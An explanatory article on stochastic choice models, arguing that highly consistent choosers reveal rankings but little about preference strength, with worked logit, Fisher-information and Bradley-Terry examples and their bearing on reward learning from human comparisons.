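# Why highly consistent human choosers reveal less about how much they value options

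## How choice models turn randomness into strength of preference

A choice model is a mathematical rule that relates how much a person values some options to how often they pick each one. Economists fit these models to consumers' decisions, psychologists to judgments of weight or brightness, and AI developers to people's opinions of a chatbot's answers. Most choice models in common use assume that people choose more consistently between two options when they value them more differently. Under this assumption, researchers can infer how strongly a person prefers an option from how often they choose it. Someone who picks an apple over a pear 55 times in 100 would have a weak preference for apples, and someone who picks it 90 times would have a stronger one.

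This reasoning is harder to apply when a person takes the apple all 100 times. That person certainly prefers apples, but we can't tell from the choices how strongly, because a slight preference held very steadily and an overwhelming one could both have produced them.

### Rankings and gaps

Suppose a commuter likes the train best, the bus next and walking least. This ranking is ordinal information, which gives only the order of the options. Cardinal information also includes how large the gaps between options are relative to each other. Researchers represent it by giving each option a utility (usually called a reward in machine learning), a number for how much the person values it. The commuter's utilities might be 10 for the train, 9 for the bus and 0 for walking, or they might be 10, 1 and 0. Both sets give the same ranking, so a commuter who always chooses the option they value more would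 make the same choice between any two options under either set.

The two commuters should choose differently when one option is risky. Suppose the bus always comes, but the train runs only half the time, and anyone who finds it cancelled has to walk. If each commuter weights the outcomes by their probability, going to the station is worth 5 to both. The first commuter should take the bus, which is worth 9 to them, while the second should try the train, because the bus is worth only 1 to them.

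"Strength of preference" means the difference in utility between two options, called the value gap and written Δ. Utility, like temperature, has no natural zero or unit, so a gap of 3 is meaningful only when compared with another gap. *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (Davidson, Siegel and Suppes, 1955) illustrates this with four options whose utilities came out as 0, 1, 2 and 3. If those numbers are a real measurement, the step from the first option to the third is twice the step from the third to the fourth. That ratio has consequences for the person's other choices, which an experimenter can test. If the tests fail, it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

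### The logit choice model

The most widely used rule for getting from gaps to choices is the logit choice model. It gives the probability p that a person picks the better of two options as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−βΔ)).

Here β is the consistency parameter, which describes how reliably the person picks the better option at a given value gap. At β = 0 the person is flipping a coin, and as β goes to infinity the person never errs. A consistent chooser is somebody with a high β, who gives nearly the same answer each time a question comes round again. With β set to 1, the rule gives these probabilities:

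| Value gap Δ | Probability of picking the better option | Picks of the worse option in 100 tries, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 38 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 27 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | fewer than 1 |

One way to derive the rule is to assume that, each time a person chooses, a new random error is added to each option's utility and the person picks the option with the higher total. The errors often reverse the order of two options when their true utilities are close, but rarely when the gap is large. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, this process gives exactly the logit formula, with a larger β when the errors are smaller.

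Solving the formula for the value gap, Δ = ln(p/(1 − p))/β, turns the randomness in a person's choices into a strength of preference. With β = 1, a person who picks an option three times in four has a value gap of about 1.1, and a person who picks it nine times in ten has a gap of about 2.2, twice as large. β has to be set separately, because choice frequencies determine only the product βΔ. The formula also gives no finite value gap for a person who picks the same option every time.

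This model has many names because several fields developed it separately or borrowed it from one another. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1929 to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalized it in 1952. In the 1970s Daniel McFadden developed a version for choices among many options, the multinomial logit, and economists soon used it to model consumer behaviour, as the history *Probabilising the consumer* recounts. AI researchers often call a person who follows the rule "Boltzmann-rational". The choice probabilities depend only on differences in utility, so adding the same constant to every option's utility leaves them unchanged.

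### A bet offered fourteen times

The statistician Frederick Mosteller and the psychology student Philip Nogee collected some of the first data of this kind on real preferences for *An Experimental Measurement of Utility* (1951). They wanted to find out whether anyone could measure the utility of money in a laboratory. According to Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*, ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen accepted or refused bets on poker dice from February to May 1949. They knew the odds and played for real money, with a dollar each at the start of every session.

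*Beyond choice* (Butler, Isoni and colleagues, 2013) reproduces one man's choices from an experiment by Mosteller and Nogee. They offered him a bet with a two-thirds chance of winning a prize and a one-third chance of losing 5 cents. They varied the prize between 7 and 16 cents and offered him the bet 14 times at each prize. He always refused at 7 cents and always accepted at 16. In between, he accepted more often as the prize rose, and from 9 to 12 cents he sometimes accepted and sometimes refused the same bet. From how often he accepted at each prize, Mosteller and Nogee estimated that he would accept half the time at 10.6 cents.

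A plot of his acceptances against the prize is an S-shaped curve, which shows two different things. The first is what he values, which is reflected in the curve's midpoint. This is his indifference point, the prize at which he switches from mostly refusing to mostly accepting. On average the bet makes money at any prize above 2.5 cents, so he was turning down favorable bets, and the midpoint measures how favorable a bet had to be before he would usually accept it. With some theory, the midpoint also gives cardinal information. Suppose no change has a utility of 0 and losing 5 cents has a utility of −1. If he weighs outcomes by their chances, then at the point of indifference two-thirds of the utility of winning 10.6 cents must balance one-third of the loss, so winning 10.6 cents has a utility of 0.5. Mosteller and Nogee repeated this at other odds to draw a utility curve for each person.

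The other reading is the curve's slope, which reflects consistency. Butler and colleagues explain that the curve gets flatter as the noise in a person's judgment grows. For example, two imaginary bettors both have a midpoint of 10.6 cents, and the value gap is the distance in cents from that midpoint. At a prize of 11.6 cents, the bettor with a β of 2 accepts 88 times in 100, while the one with a β of 0.5 accepts 62 times, because the first chooses more consistently even though both value the bet equally. A perfectly consistent bettor with the same midpoint would jump from never accepting to always accepting at 10.6 cents. He would have the same utility for 10.6 cents as the other two, but there would be no gradual slope from which to judge how much he liked the bets on either side.

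Even the real subject's choice curve flattened at both ends. He accepted the bet 14 times out of 14 when the prize was 16 cents, and he would presumably have done the same for a dollar, though he would surely have liked that bet much more. By contrast, one of the Harvard students answered so erratically that Mosteller and Nogee could not find a utility curve for him.

The results moderately supported the method. The experimenters used the curves to predict how the same people would respond to more complicated bets, and they reported that the predictions were in the right direction but not as good as they had hoped. Davidson and colleagues objected that the design did not clearly test whether the utilities had the properties of a cardinal scale. The design also assumed that the bettors' sense of the odds matched the true odds.

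### From sensation to utility

Mosteller and Nogee took their definition of indifference from psychology, which had long used people's confusions between stimuli as a form of measurement. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, who founded the experimental study of sensation, studied how the size of a physical stimulus relates to the strength of the feeling it produces. People who compare two weights are more likely to call the lighter one heavier as the true difference shrinks, so the rate of mistakes can measure how far apart the weights feel. In 1927 Louis Leon Thurstone turned this into a general method. When someone is asked repeatedly which of two lights is brighter, the answers fluctuate, and Thurstone used the frequency of the fluctuation to place the lights on a scale. The method does not need a physical measurement of the stimulus, so researchers can apply it to things that have none, such as the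 appeal of a bet.

In economics, by contrast, the neoclassical view after John Hicks and Roy Allen's 1934 work was that utilities are purely ordinal, as Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues note in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* (2025). The economist Gérard Debreu brought the psychologists' idea into utility theory with *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). Under his definition, a set of numbers is a utility function if a person is more likely to choose a over b than c over d exactly when the gap between a and b is larger than the gap between c and d. The definition uses choice probabilities and doesn't require bets or prices.

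An experimenter can go from comparing gaps in utility to measuring them by finding midpoints. If a person picks a over m exactly as often as m over b, then m lies halfway between a and b in utility. With a rich enough set of options, the experimenter can keep halving intervals this way. If the choice probabilities are also consistent with one another, they determine the utilities except for the choice of zero and unit.

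*Probabilistic Choice Induced by Strength of Preference* (Cavagnaro and Regenwetter, 2023) gives an example of how choice frequencies can add information to a ranking. Three shops sell the same computer with different promotions: a sure $25, an even chance of $40, or a one-in-ten chance of $100. Two hypothetical buyers rank them in that order. For the first buyer, the gap in value is 1.9 between first and second place and 17.1 between second and third. For the second buyer, these gaps are 1.1 and 1.0. The units differ between buyers, so the gaps can only be compared within each buyer. The first buyer will choose second place over third more reliably than first over second, while the second buyer will be slightly more reliable in choosing first over second. With enough repeated choices, a researcher could tell the buyers apart even though their rankings are identical.

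Cavagnaro and Regenwetter are wary of inferring much more. They add a third buyer, who dislikes risk while the first seeks it, but whose gaps fall in the same order as the first buyer's. To tell these two apart, a researcher has to rely on the exact shape of the curve that converts gaps into choice probabilities. Cavagnaro and Regenwetter regard the logit shape as a convenience with little psychological theory behind it.

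### Annotators and reward models

AI developers adopted the same model because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer or a graceful movement, but most people can look at two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used contractors as annotators, people who compare AI outputs so that developers can use their choices in training. The annotators watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program and chose which they preferred. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a neural network that scores outputs, by adjusting the scores until the logit rule gave high probability to the annotators' choices. They compared the result to chess ratings, where the difference in points between two players predicts how often one will beat the other. They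 trained the program on these scores instead of a hand-written goal.

Chatbot developers use the same method with written answers instead of clips. They first train a language model to follow requests, then collect comparisons and fit a reward model, and finally train the language model to produce answers that score well (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). This is now only one part of how companies finish a model. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) reports that the logit rule is still the predominant choice for learning from comparisons. It adds that AI systems now sometimes supply the labels and that real data may not follow the rule.

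Christiano and colleagues had already modified the plain formula by assuming that a contractor answers at random 10% of the time, whichever clips are shown. They did so because people still make some mistakes even when one option is far better. Under the plain formula, those mistakes would count as evidence that the gap between the options is modest.

### The claim and the disputes around it

The problem with perfectly consistent choices was known from the beginning. In *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory* (1958), Davidson and Marschak used the same definition of utility as Debreu and quoted the old adage from sensation research that "equally often noticed differences are equal", unless people notice them always or never. For example, anyone will always take 6 cents over 5, and $5,000 over nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition implies that the two differences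 in utility are equal, which they called "intuitively absurd". Their theory avoided the problem by assuming that no choice is ever certain. They thought a proper solution might be far from trivial and did not attempt one.

The general claim is that the more consistent a person's choices are, the less they reveal about how strongly the person prefers one option to another, and that perfectly consistent choices reveal only which option the person prefers. This is hard to dispute when the pair of options is fixed and the only data are which one the person took. The opposing view is that the problem lies in the choices offered. Offering 6 cents against 5 reveals little, but a consistent person who faces a series of well-chosen offers will switch at a sharp point, and that point measures a tradeoff more precisely than any number of inconsistent choices could.

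Other researchers measure strength of preference without using choice frequencies. Butler and colleagues asked people to report how much better the chosen option was, and others use payments, gambles or the time a person takes to decide. Researchers also disagree about whether inconsistent choices reflect weak preference. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues find that they largely do, while others have recently argued that people vary their choices on purpose because they like to mix.

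## The mathematical case that perfect consistency hides the size of a preference

The claim is strongest when the researcher already knows β. Choice frequencies determine only the product βΔ (the scale problem), but a researcher who knows β can divide it out. Even then, a very consistent person's answers leave the size of the gap Δ largely undetermined.

*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two people who compare options A and B, where A is only slightly better. The first person is perfectly consistent and always picks A. A learner can conclude that A is better, and further answers add nothing. The second person sometimes mixes up options of similar value, so they usually pick A but occasionally B. Such mistakes are common only when the gap in value is small, so they show the learner that A is only slightly better.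 The paper assumes that the learner knows in advance how error-prone each person is, so the scale problem cannot explain why the second person's answers reveal more about the gap.

### Twenty answers out of twenty

Suppose a person chooses between A and B n times and picks A k times. To estimate the gap, the researcher puts the observed frequency k/n in place of p in the inverted logit formula. The result is the maximum-likelihood estimate, the gap that makes the observed answers most probable. With β = 1 and 20 repetitions, the estimates are:

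| Picks of A out of 20 | Best-fitting gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.20 |
| 15 | 1.10 |
| 18 | 2.20 |
| 19 | 2.94 |
| 20 | infinite |

One more pick has little effect in the middle of the table, where going from 10 to 11 moves the estimate by 0.2. The effect is much larger near the end, and going from 19 to 20 moves the estimate from about 3 to infinity.

The estimated gap is infinite because the probability of 20 identical answers is p²⁰, and p keeps rising with the gap. If the gap were 3, the person would give 20 identical answers 38% of the time. At a gap of 5 they would do so 87% of the time, and at 10, 99.9%. A larger gap always fits better, but the improvement eventually becomes tiny, so the answers give almost no reason to prefer a gap of 10 to a gap of 6, or a gap of 1,000 to either.

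The researcher can still rule out small gaps. If p were below 0.86, the chance of 20 identical answers would be under 5%, so the researcher can be 95% confident that p is at least 0.86 and βΔ is at least 1.8. The answers give no upper limit at any confidence level. More repetition raises the lower bound on βΔ slowly, to 3.5 after 100 identical answers and 5.8 after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in repetitions adds about 2.3.

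The researcher divides by β to get a bound on the gap itself. Twenty identical answers mean a gap of at least 1.8 for a person with β = 1, at least 0.23 for one with β = 8, and at least 0.11 for one with β = 16. The bound is lower for more consistent people because they would give the same 20 answers even if the gap were tiny. As β goes to infinity, the bound shrinks to zero, and the researcher knows only that A is better.

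A Bayesian researcher, who starts with a prior (a set of beliefs about which gaps are plausible) and updates it on the answers, does get a finite estimate. But when the answers are unanimous, that estimate depends mostly on the prior. With β = 1 again, a researcher who starts by treating every gap between 0 and 10 as equally likely has an average estimate of about 6.6 after 20 identical answers. Extending the range to 100 raises the estimate to about 52.

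According to an old adage, differences that people notice equally often are equal, unless people notice them always or never. The logit curve shows why this exception is needed. When βΔ is 8, a person picks the worse option about once in 3,000 tries, and when it is 16, about once in 9 million. The second gap is twice the first, but in an experiment of ordinary length people would notice both every time.

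Thurstone, in *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, added a different restriction, that the rule is valid only when all the specimens being compared are equally ambiguous. He imagined several hundred judges comparing specimens of handwriting. One gap in quality is 50% larger than another, yet the judges notice both equally often, 71 times in 100, because the specimens on either side of the larger gap are more ambiguous. In the logit model, this restriction amounts to requiring the same β for every pair. The "always or never" exception applies even when that requirement is met.

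### Ford's condition

Most studies compare more than two options, which might let a researcher measure a gap indirectly. If a person always picks coffee over tea, their choices between each of these and juice might show how far apart the two are. In 1957 the mathematician Lester Ford worked out exactly when this is possible. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, state his condition for sports teams, but it applies to any options. The estimated values are all finite if and only if, however the options are split into two groups, each group has at least one option that was chosen over an option in the other.

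A perfectly consistent ranking always allows such a split. If the favorite is in one group and everything else is in the other, the favorite has won every comparison between them. Splitting the ranking at any other point also works. If the researcher adds a constant to the utility of everything in the winning group, the probabilities of choices within each group stay the same, because the utility differences there don't change. But every observed choice between the groups becomes more probable. A larger constant therefore always fits the data better, so the estimates grow without limit, as before.

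Statisticians call the extreme case complete separation. Butler and Whelan explain that the model then gives a probability of 1 to every outcome that occurred, and that any set of numbers in the right order separates the data equally well. We can therefore recover the ranking of the options but not the size of the gaps between them.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* credits the proof to Zermelo as well as Ford, nearly three decades earlier.

 

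In that paper, Bong and Rinaldo (2021) also point out that a researcher can check the condition only after seeing the results. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) gives a convenient way to do so. The researcher draws an arrow from each option to every option it has beaten at least once. The condition holds if you can get from any option to any other by following the arrows. In a perfectly consistent ranking, every arrow leads from a higher option to a lower one, so you can't get back up and the condition fails.

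When a person's choices are almost perfectly consistent, the estimated sizes of their preferences depend heavily on one or two mistakes. Suppose a person with β = 1 compares each pair of coffee, tea and juice ten times, and always ranks them in that order. None of the gaps has a finite estimate. Now change one of the 30 answers, so that juice beats coffee once. The wins now form a loop, which makes the estimates finite. The model puts coffee 2.3 above tea and tea 2.3 above juice, even though the person never picked tea over coffee. A second slip of the same kind would reduce both gaps to 1.6. If the single slip had instead been juice over tea, the estimated gap between those two would be 2.2, and coffee would remain infinitely far above both.

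The larger the gaps between options, the longer a researcher must wait for such mistakes. Bong and Rinaldo cite earlier work showing that finite estimates are likely when there are enough comparisons and the scores cover a small range. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) bounds the risk that all the answers for some pair go one way, and the bound falls to zero as the number of repetitions grows. So for any finite β, enough repetition eventually produces the mistakes, but the number needed can be very large. With 20 repetitions of one pair, the chance of unanimous answers is about 0.2% when βΔ is 1, but 87% when it is 5 and over 99% when it is 8.

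If a researcher asks about each pair only once, every person looks perfectly consistent on every pair. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that a yes-or-no choice shows which option a person prefers but not how strongly. A standard reward model therefore has to infer strength from how different comparisons fit together.

Consistent preferences can also harm training. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) discusses mathematics problems, where a correct answer is always preferred to an incorrect one. Direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on the logit rule, so it treats such a preference as an infinite difference in reward. Fitting that preference exactly would push the probability of the wrong answer to zero, however strongly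 the developers penalize departures from the original model. Wrong solutions often share much of their text with correct ones, so pushing down their probability can make the model worse overall.

The model can still learn the order of the options. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that a noisy-choice model can fit perfectly consistent preferences by scaling up the rewards, which brings its predicted probabilities closer to 0 and 1. But the final scale then depends on when training stops, or on any penalty for large rewards, not on how strongly anyone preferred one option to another.

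### How much one choice reveals

An infinite estimate occurs only when the chooser makes none of the expected mistakes. Fisher information also applies when the chooser makes some. It measures how precisely one observation lets us estimate an unknown quantity, and it depends on how sharply the probability of an observation changes as that quantity changes. If a small change in the gap would make the observed choice much more or less likely, the choice helps to tell neighboring gaps apart.

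Let y be 1 if the person picks the better option and 0 if they pick the worse one. The logarithm of the probability of their choice is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).

Under the logit rule, p rises with the gap at the rate βp(1 − p). Differentiating the expression above with respect to Δ therefore gives

β(1 − p)y − βp(1 − y) = β(y − p).

Fisher information is the average of the square of this slope. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, so the information about Δ from one choice is

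I(Δ) = β²p(1 − p).

A higher β increases β², which reflects a steeper choice curve, where a given change in the gap has a larger effect on behavior. But it also brings p closer to 1, which lowers p(1 − p). For large βΔ, p(1 − p) shrinks roughly like exp(−βΔ), much faster than β² grows. The table shows the result for a gap of 1.

| β | Probability of picking the better option | Average choices per mistake | Fisher information about Δ |
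|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.525 | 2.1 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 3.7 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 8.4 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.917 | 12 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 56 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | about 3,000 | 0.02 |
| 16 | 0.9999999 | about 9 million | 0.00003 |

The most informative person in the table has a β of 2.4 and picks the better option about 92% of the time. Setting the derivative of β²p(1 − p) with respect to β to zero gives βΔ(2p − 1) = 2, so the peak is at βΔ ≈ 2.4 for any gap Δ. A fairly consistent chooser who errs about once in 12 choices therefore reveals more about the size of a preference than an erratic chooser or a perfect one.

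For a long series of independent choices, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. A hundred choices give a standard error of about 0.15 at β = 2.4 and 0.23 at β = 1. At β = 0.1 it is about 2, twice the gap. The approximation fails for very consistent people. At β = 8, a hundred choices would be unanimous about 97% of the time, and the researcher would then have no finite estimate of the gap.

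Below the peak, then, people reveal more as they become more consistent, and at β = 0 their choices are coin flips that carry no information. Barnett and colleagues reach the same conclusion in a proof about learning from many answers. They measure how much evidence an average answer provides against a wrong set of utilities. This evidence is zero when β is 0. When β is infinite, it is zero for any comparison on which the true and wrong utilities give the same order. For any β in between, random questions eventually lead the learner to the right utilities.

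Measuring the size of a preference can take many answers. Suppose the true gap is 1 and a researcher wants enough answers to favor it over a gap of 2 by odds of 20 to 1. Based on the average evidence per answer, the researcher needs about 36 answers from a person with β = 1, about 1,300 from a person with β = 8, and about 1.8 million from a person with β = 16. Answers from a person with β = 0.1 also give little evidence, so the researcher needs about 2,400 of them.

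### Lopsided pairs in AI training

In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons. They show that the error in an estimated reward is roughly the error in the estimated choice probability divided by the slope of the choice curve. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in probability becomes a large error in reward. For example, if p lies between 0.72 and 0.74, the possible values of βΔ span only 0.1. If p lies between 0.97 and 0.99, they span 1.1, from 3.5 to 4.6.

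For this reason, the data earlier methods needed to guarantee good results grew exponentially with the range of the rewards. Chen and colleagues argue that this was a weakness of the methods, not just of the proofs. Some of those methods compare a model's new answers with answers from an older, weaker model. The new answer wins nearly every time, even when it is mediocre, so the comparison gives little guidance on how to improve it. Chen and colleagues' method periodically replaces the weaker model with a better one, and the data it needs grows only polynomially with the range.

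The proof in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) avoids lopsided pairs by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. With β = 1, no answer can then beat another more than about 73% of the time, so the choice curve never gets flat. The guarantee does not cover questions on which people nearly always agree.

Wide gaps help, however, when the aim is only to rank options. Pukdee and colleagues count a learned score as accurate if it ranks pairs correctly, and an error in the estimated gap can reverse a pair only if it is at least as large as the gap. In a simulation with 16 items, they spaced the true scores evenly without changing their order, which moved the closest items further apart. The learned rankings became more accurate, especially when there were few comparisons. Almost any reasonably large positive gap predicts the same choices for a lopsided pair, which makes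 the pair easy to rank but its gap hard to measure.

All these calculations hold the pair of options fixed. The peak depends on the product βΔ, so a person who is too consistent for one pair may be ideal for another. With a gap of 1, someone with β = 8 provides 0.02 units of information per choice, a tenth of what someone with β = 1 provides. With a gap of 0.3, the person with β = 8 picks the better option 92% of the time and provides 4.9 units, about 20 times as much as the person with β = 1.

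## Simulations in which less rational teachers tell a learner more

Developers who train AI systems on human comparisons usually collect answers from many people and then treat them all as one person with a single β, even though some are more careful or more expert than others. Between 2021 and 2023, researchers based mostly at the University of California, Berkeley, built simulations in which sending the questions to the most reliable people was often the wrong policy. They call the person who answers a teacher and the program that infers the utilities a learner, and they describe a teacher with a higher β as more rational.

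### Choosing a teacher for each question

Barnett and colleagues turned their example of a perfect chooser and an error-prone one into an algorithm. The learner's belief assigns a probability to every possible set of utilities. At each step, the algorithm draws a random pair of options and calculates, for each teacher, how accurate the learner's belief would be after an answer, averaging over the two answers the teacher might give. It then asks the teacher with the best expected result and updates the belief by Bayes' rule.

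The researchers tested ways of choosing teachers using imaginary restaurants, each with scores from 1 to 10 for cleanliness and spiciness and a yes or no for vegan food. A restaurant's utility was a weighted sum of these features, with three unknown weights between −10 and 10. All 21 teachers shared the same weights, but their consistency, β, ranged from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.2. The learner asked 100 questions, and the researchers repeated this 100 times with new weights. Choosing teachers by expected gain gave the learner more accurate beliefs than always asking the most consistent teacher, picking one at random, or always asking the one with β = 1.

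At first, the best teacher to ask was one with a high β, but the most informative β fell as answers accumulated. A smaller example shows why. Suppose a learner thinks the gap between two restaurants is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3. The table gives the average information in one answer, measured in bits, where one bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities.

| What the learner still considers possible | β = 1 | β = 4 | Perfectly consistent |
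|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1 or 3 | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0 |

At the start, the learner mainly needs to know which restaurant is better, and a consistent teacher's first answer shows this. When the learner is unsure only about how much better it is, a perfect teacher's answers provide no information. An answer from the teacher with β = 1 is then about eight times as informative as one from the teacher with β = 4, but it still provides only 0.07 bits.

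Barnett and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the learner's belief directly. High βs were best when the belief was very broad or centered on zero, which leaves the direction open. When the belief was narrow and lay to one side of zero, a β of around 1 could be best. They also warn against the common practice of choosing questions to rule out as much of the current belief as possible. A higher β looks better by that standard even when the resulting belief is no more accurate.

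"Less rational" is relative here, because the effect of β depends on the units of utility. With weights and scores this large, two random restaurants typically differed by about 30 units. At that gap, even a teacher with β = 1 would pick the worse restaurant only about once in ten trillion tries. The teachers were therefore extremely consistent on most pairs, and nearly all the informative mistakes must have come from the few pairs with similar utilities. The researchers drew pairs at random to isolate the effect of choosing teachers.

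### What later versions added

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) lets the learner decide when to ask as well as whom, and attaches a penalty to asking each teacher. In its main example, a program recommends conferences to a doctoral student, for whom applied papers have a utility of 8, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. One conference offers 80% applied papers and 20% theory, for an average utility of 6.6. A second offers 20% applied and 80% benchmarks, for an average of 5.6. If applied papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the student would still rank the three types in the same order, but the averages would be 5.0 and 5.2, so the second conference would be the better recommendation.

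The program can ask three professors, with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. Freedman and colleagues point out that the professor with β = 0.01 will sometimes be more informative than the one with β = 50. This is true in principle, but the professor with β = 0.01 would pick the better type only 50.7% of the time when comparing applied and benchmark papers. By the Fisher information formula, the program would need about 40,000 such answers to estimate the gap between the two types with a standard error of 1, and each simulation lasted only 1,000 steps.

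The full algorithm learned the relevance scores more accurately, and earned more, than a version that could not choose its professor. Part of that advantage may come from avoiding the professor with β = 0, so the result is stronger evidence for choosing teachers in general than for choosing noisy ones. Price can be another reason to ask a less reliable source. In a second simulation, the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests, from a $1.20 symptom survey to a $62 laboratory test, and the algorithm had to weigh accuracy against cost.

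Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) prove in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the most rational teacher is not necessarily the most informative. Their method chooses the pair and the teacher together to reduce the overall uncertainty about the utilities as much as possible. For any given pair, the benefit of asking a teacher rises with the Fisher information from a single choice, which peaks at a finite β. They also let a teacher's β vary by subject, since someone may judge music well and economics badly.

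Their main simulation, however, hardly tests that proof. The average gap between the options was about 0.26, so the most informative teacher for a typical pair would have had a β of around 9. No teacher's β exceeded 2, so the most consistent one available was usually the best to ask. The simulation does show that choosing which pairs to ask about helped more than choosing which teachers to ask. After 1,000 answers, the error in the estimated utilities was 3.30 when the program picked both at random, 2.16 when it chose only the teachers, 1.48 when it chose only the pairs, and 1.25 when it chose both.

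Liu and colleagues advise developers not to send legal questions only to lawyers and judges. That advice relies on an assumption all these models share, that the teachers have the same utilities and differ only in how reliably they act on them. But a layperson who disagrees with a lawyer may value different qualities in an answer. The learner would treat that disagreement as a mistake and infer that the two answers they compared were close in value.

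### Biased people who never waver

In the studies so far, the randomness in a teacher's choices reveals the size of the gap in value between options. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had already found in *Human irrationality* that randomness is not required. They simulated people with various biases, most of whom always did the same thing in the same situation.

Each simulated person faced a decision problem with ten states and two possible actions in each state. Each action led by chance to one of two next states. Three of the states paid rewards, and each reward could take four values, which gave 64 possible combinations. The learner watched the person make up to 30 moves, knew exactly how that person made decisions, and tried to work out the true combination. The simulations covered 20 randomly generated problems.

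A rational person in this setting takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting future rewards almost as heavily as immediate ones. Chan and colleagues changed one part of that calculation at a time. For example, one person exaggerated the chance of good outcomes, while others looked only a few moves ahead or cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. The simulations also included a person who followed the logit rule. When the learner could watch enough moves, every bias except one had at least one setting that let it infer the rewards better than it could from a rational person. The exception was modeled on prospect theory, in which each further increase in a gain or loss matters less to people, and losses may matter more than gains.

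With 30 moves, the most informative person was an optimist whose choices contained no randomness. The second most informative treated the possible outcomes of an action as almost equally likely, and the third was a logit chooser with β = 10. These comparisons use the best setting found for each bias, and many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. The simulations therefore show that a bias can help, but not that biased people are usually more informative.

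A driving simulation shows that a consistent person can reveal more by being short-sighted. The driver wants to merge into the next lane while keeping up speed, and the learner has to work out which of four possible weights the driver puts on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges much the same way at every weight, so the learner learns almost nothing. A driver who plans only three steps ahead merges normally at low weights but swerves off the road at high ones to overtake the car in front. This difference gives the learner about half the information it needs to identify the weight.

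In both cases, the behavior is informative because it changes with the utilities. Random mistakes do this under the logit rule, and so does a fixed habit if it leads to different actions when the person's preferences are stronger or weaker.

Chan and colleagues proved two propositions about how large the difference can be. The first concerns people who never choose at random. If one action is always the best and the only unknown is how good it is, a rational person takes it every time, which reveals nothing about its value. Another person could use their actions as a code. Two actions in each of three states allow eight patterns of behavior, so this person could assign a different pattern to each of eight possible values and reveal the value completely. Chan and colleagues call this behavior contrived.

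The other proposition replaces the code with the logit rule. One option is worth 0 and the other is worth some whole number from 1 upwards. A rational person always takes the valuable option, whatever its value. A logit chooser takes it with a probability that is different for each possible value. The proposition is correct that knowing this probability exactly would reveal the value, but a learner has to estimate it from choices, which could take a very long time. With β = 1, the person picks the worthless option about once in 8,100 tries if the other is worth 9, and about once in 22,000 if it is worth 10.

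### The price of a wrong model

All these gains depend on the learner knowing how the person decides. Chan and colleagues also tested a learner that assumed everyone followed the logit rule with β = 10, whatever their real bias. Its inferences were sometimes so poor that it would have done better to ignore the behavior and keep its initial belief. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases under the right one.

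One example is a person who walks to a small reward nearby because they plan too few moves ahead to take account of a larger one. A learner that assumes the logit rule concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one. Learners that knew the kind of bias but had its strength wrong often still did much better than those that assumed the logit rule, as did learners that assumed the wrong form of short-sightedness.

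Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that errors in β alone can also harm learning. Suppose somebody picks an option that is worth 1 unit less than the alternative. Under the true utilities, a learner that assumes β = 1 gives this mistake a probability of 27%. A learner that assumes β = 10 gives it a probability of 1 in 22,000, so a single such mistake leads it to nearly rule out the true utilities. Ghosal and colleagues advise developers to err on the side of assuming too low a β. In their simulations, doing so led to behavior about as good as using the right β, but the inferred utilities were further from the true ones, which matters to anyone who wants to know how strong a preference is.

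### Watching someone who is still learning

People try other options before they settle on a favorite and always pick it. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, asked what an observer can learn from that earlier period. They used a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average payoffs. The observer sees each choice but never the payoffs.

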